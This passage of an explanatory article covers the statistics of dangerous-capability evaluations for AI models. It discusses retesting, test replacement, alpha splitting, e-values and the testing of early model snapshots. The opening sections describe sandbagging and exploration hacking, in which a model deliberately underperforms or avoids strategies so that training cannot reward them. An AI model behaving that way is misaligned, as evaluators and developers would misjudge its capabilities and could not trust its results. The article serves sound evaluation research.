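- The model must try the good strategies often enough for training to reward them. A model could avoid them on purpose, which researchers call *exploration hacking*.

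Developers can check the method on *password-locked* models, which other researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If training without the password restores the hidden ability, the method works on at least that kind of sandbagging. Redwood Research admits that a model that learned to sandbag by itself might sandbag differently, and that nobody can run this check for an ability too advanced to demonstrate.

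Redwood Research also suggests that a developer could skip the special training if it can show that sandbagging is unlikely. Evidence could include the model's inability to work out how to sandbag. Redwood considered this roughly true of models at the time, but it is no longer a safe assumption for a model like Astra. A developer could still point to scores that follow the trend from earlier models, or that vary sensibly between harder and easier tasks. Those arguments depend on judgment, and no p-value includes them.

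### Testing until the model passes

A developer that fails to get a certificate will probably want to test again. If a model is exactly at the threshold and each independent test has a 5 percent chance of a false clearance, the chance that it clears at least once in five tries is

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226.

Developers may be tempted to retest because it also helps safe models. As calculated earlier, a safe model has only an 11 percent chance of clearing ten reference tests at once. The table shows what happens if the developer retests each domain the model did not clear, using fresh tasks each time.

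| Tries allowed per domain | Safe model gets the certificate | Highest chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | 66% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 92% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 22.6% |

The last column applies to a model that is exactly at the threshold in one domain and certain to clear the rest. If the developer reports only the final round, every p-value will be at or below 0.05 and a reader will see no sign of the earlier tries.

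Developers sometimes have good reasons to repeat a test. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The error rate rises if testers look for such faults only after results they dislike. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before the test, what would make a run invalid, and checking good results as closely as bad ones.

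Replacing a test has the same effect as repeating it if the developer replaces only the tests that block clearance. In the Astra card, OpenAI retires two biology tests at the Critical level and introduces three new ones. It says it planned the change before testing Astra, and it publishes the old results one last time. Astra was below the threshold on both old tests, so retiring them did not help it pass. OpenAI is also considering retiring two tests at the High level because models may have reached the tests' ceiling. Astra was above the threshold on both once refusals counted as successes, so a future certificate would be easier to get without them. The developer would need to show that the replacements are at least as hard to clear.

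### Retests that keep the error rate

Unplanned retesting breaks the guarantee, and the simplest remedy is to decide on the number of tries in advance and divide alpha among them. With two tries at 0.025 each, the chance of a false clearance in a domain is at most 5 percent, whether or not the tries are independent. If they are independent, a safe model would get the certificate for ten domains 39 percent of the time. The developer would run about 30 percent more tasks on average than for a single round, since it repeats only the tests that did not clear. With the same number of tasks in one larger round, a safe model would get the certificate 29 percent of the time. Planned retesting can therefore be better than a single test.

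A sequential test, such as the one Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, lets the developer stop whenever the evidence reaches a boundary. But a developer may not know in advance whether it will want another evaluation next month. *E-values* allow for this. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the e-value is at least 1/alpha, which is 20 at the 0.05 level. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value can reach 20 at most 5 percent of the time, because reaching it more often would push the average above 1.

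Grünwald and colleagues explain e-values as bets against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets at odds that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. After each bet, the gambler can stop or stake the whole sum on the next one. No rule for stopping or continuing can make the bets profitable on average if the null hypothesis is true, so in that case the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The tester can likewise multiply the e-values from successive evaluations, even if earlier results influenced the decision to continue.

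The running ratio in the earlier sequential test, which compared a threshold of 5 percent with a safe rate of 1 percent, is an e-value. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, and a success multiplies it by 0.2. For a model exactly at the threshold, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, and for a more dangerous model it is lower.

Suppose a model succeeds on one of 59 tasks. The e-value is about 2.2, so the domain does not clear. The developer then runs 59 fresh tasks and the model fails them all, for an e-value of 11.4. The two e-values multiply to about 25, so the domain now clears with the 5 percent guarantee intact. An ordinary test would also have cleared the model on the second round alone, but its guarantee would not have covered the retest.

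The drawback, as in the earlier sequential test, is that a run with no successes has to reach 73 tasks instead of 59. The developer also has to keep the bad results. If the model succeeded on three of the first 59 tasks, it would have to fail another 134 in a row to clear the domain. The added tasks must also be new, because a model that always fails the same 59 tasks would produce a convincing product if the developer ran them twice.

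### Evidence from one version and the release of another

Developers test many versions of a model during training. If five versions are equally dangerous and the developer releases the first to clear, the chance of a false clearance is again 22.6 percent, even with only one test per version. If the developer requires all five to clear, the chance is at most 5 percent. OpenAI follows a similar rule for some of Astra's biology scores, reporting the better performance of the standard model and a version trained not to refuse.

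E-values do not solve this problem. Multiplying the e-value for an early version of a model by the e-value for a later version tests the hypothesis that both are dangerous, and rejecting it shows only that at least one is safe. The early result counts toward the later version only if the developer can argue that the training in between did not add the capability.

Outside testers often have to work with early versions of a model. METR (2026) published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but its observations date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot. If the developer wants a certificate for the model it releases, it has to reserve enough time and fresh tasks to test that version.
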